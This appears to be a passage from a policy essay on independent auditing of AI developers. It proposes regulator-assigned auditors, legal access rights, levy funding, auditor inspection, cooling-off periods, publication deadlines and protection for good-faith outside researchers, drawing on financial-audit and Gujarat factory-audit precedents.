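Having a regulator assign auditors is the remedy with the best evidence behind it. If an agency drew each developer's auditor from an approved list, auditors could no longer win work by being known as lenient. Anthropic has suggested something similar. The developer could object to an auditor over security or a conflict of interest, but would have to give the agency its reasons. With so few candidates, the draw might offer little variety at first, but even with only two firms on the list, the agency would be choosing instead of the developer.

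Auditors also need a legal right of access to what they examine. Without it, even auditors assigned by a regulator would still depend on the developer. The law would have to be specific about this access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without saying what that means in practice, and they propose a shared way to describe types and levels of access. A regulator could use this to set the minimum access required for each kind of audit.

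Pooled funding would be cheap. Auditing five developers would cost $5 million a year at the minimum price Brundage and colleagues give for a moderately deep audit, and repeating a fifth of the work would add about $1 million. A levy on large developers could easily pay for this, and New York already charges them for the office that oversees its AI law. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single body that would accredit evaluators and provide funding.

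The agency that picks auditors could itself lose its independence. Politicians have already interfered with CAISI, and an agency with this power could send a hostile auditor to a company the government dislikes. A public list of auditors, a random draw from it and a budget that doesn't depend on yearly decisions would reduce this risk but not remove it, since the agency would still decide who gets onto the list.

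#### Inspecting the auditors

U.S. law limits financial auditors' conflicts of interest but still lets companies choose and pay their auditors. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. The act created a nonprofit board that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. It also limited the other services auditors could sell to their clients. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted to require companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't do so.

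Evidence from credit ratings, which the rated company often pays for, suggests that who pays the evaluator still matters. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia (2011) that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. Investors paid one agency, and the rated companies paid the other. The gap between their ratings was wider where the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake. A few large firms with valuable reputations to protect dominate financial auditing and credit ratings, but Duflo and colleagues conclude from recent American history that reputation is not enough without oversight.

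An inspection body for AI auditors is therefore worth creating, though it would probably help less than assigning auditors to companies. California's power to suspend or remove the auditors it designates is a start. The inspectors should also repeat some of the auditors' work, not just read their yearly reports. The New York Comptroller's staff learned most by checking the same 32 companies that the city had checked.

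#### Cooling-off periods and professional standards

A cooling-off period stops people from auditing a company they have just left or joining one they have just audited. California's AB 1405 requires a 12-month wait for some former staff, and OpenAI's announcement lists cooling-off periods among the protocols for its pilot.

The two directions should be treated differently. Former employees bring knowledge that auditors badly need, and they may just as easily be critical of their old employer as loyal to it. According to Bak-Coleman, American heart associations let an expert with a relevant tie to a company join the discussion of a medical guideline but not vote on the recommendations that tie affects. AI auditors could adopt a similar compromise by letting a recent former employee advise the team but not sign the conclusion.

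The prospect of a future job with the developer is a bigger problem, because the auditor can still influence the outcome. Developers can pay much more than a nonprofit, often with shares. If everyone on the audit team were banned from discussing jobs with the company during the audit and from joining it for a year afterward, the profession would lose little expertise. These rules might discourage some people from becoming auditors, so the pool would need to pay auditors well.

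Professional standards could include all of this without new legislation. AEF-1 already requires evaluators to describe their access and publication terms in a common format, which is more than most had done before. Adding a few questions could fix its gap on recent and future employment. But a voluntary standard can't give anyone a right to enter a developer's offices or stop a company from choosing an evaluator that ignores the standard.

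The terms for publishing auditors' findings need a standard too. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI issued seven principles for its assessors in September 2026, including time for the company to fix problems before publication. A delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but less sense for a finding that the company misjudged a risk. A fixed limit of, say, 90 days would stop a developer from citing repairs to postpone bad news indefinitely.

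#### Protecting uninvited researchers

Some of the most useful checks came from people nobody had appointed. The students in New York needed no employer's permission, and the Michigan team tested Epic's sepsis model with its own hospital's records. Testing a commercial AI model is riskier, because the developer may be able to close the researcher's account under its terms of use, and trying to break the model's safeguards could lead to a lawsuit under computer-misuse laws.

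Legislators could protect researchers who act in good faith, such as those who report dangerous flaws privately first and leave other users' data alone. These researchers are hard to tell apart from attackers who claim to be doing research, so the protection would need clear conditions. It would apply only to testing products the public can use. Even so, an official auditor who expects outside researchers to retest the public version has a good reason not to exaggerate its safety.

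### Could a weak audit be worse than none?

Badly designed assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people", according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026). A company can show a clean report to customers, judges and legislators, who may then stop asking questions. Without an audit, they would at least know they were relying only on the company's word.

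Gujarat's old audit system supports this objection. Factories paid for the audits, and many of the reports were false. But the regulator had little faith in the reports and barely read them, so they mainly wasted money. They would have done more harm if the regulator had believed them and inspected factories less.

The experiment is also the best reply to this objection. Gujarat already had an audit requirement, trained firms and a standard report, and the researchers made those same firms far more honest in only two years. They could not have done so if the state had waited for trustworthy auditors before requiring audits. Authorities can also question the named auditor behind a false report, while a company's vague statement about its own safety often gives them nothing to investigate.

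The harm a weak audit does depends on how it can be used. If it is an extra requirement that replaces no other safeguard, it probably won't leave the public much worse off, except for people who mistake "audited" for "safe". If passing it protects a company from lawsuits or government tests, companies will look for lenient auditors. California's legislators were therefore right not to make certification a defence to injury claims. An audit should carry more legal weight only after independent teams have repeated enough of the auditors' work to show that it is reliable.
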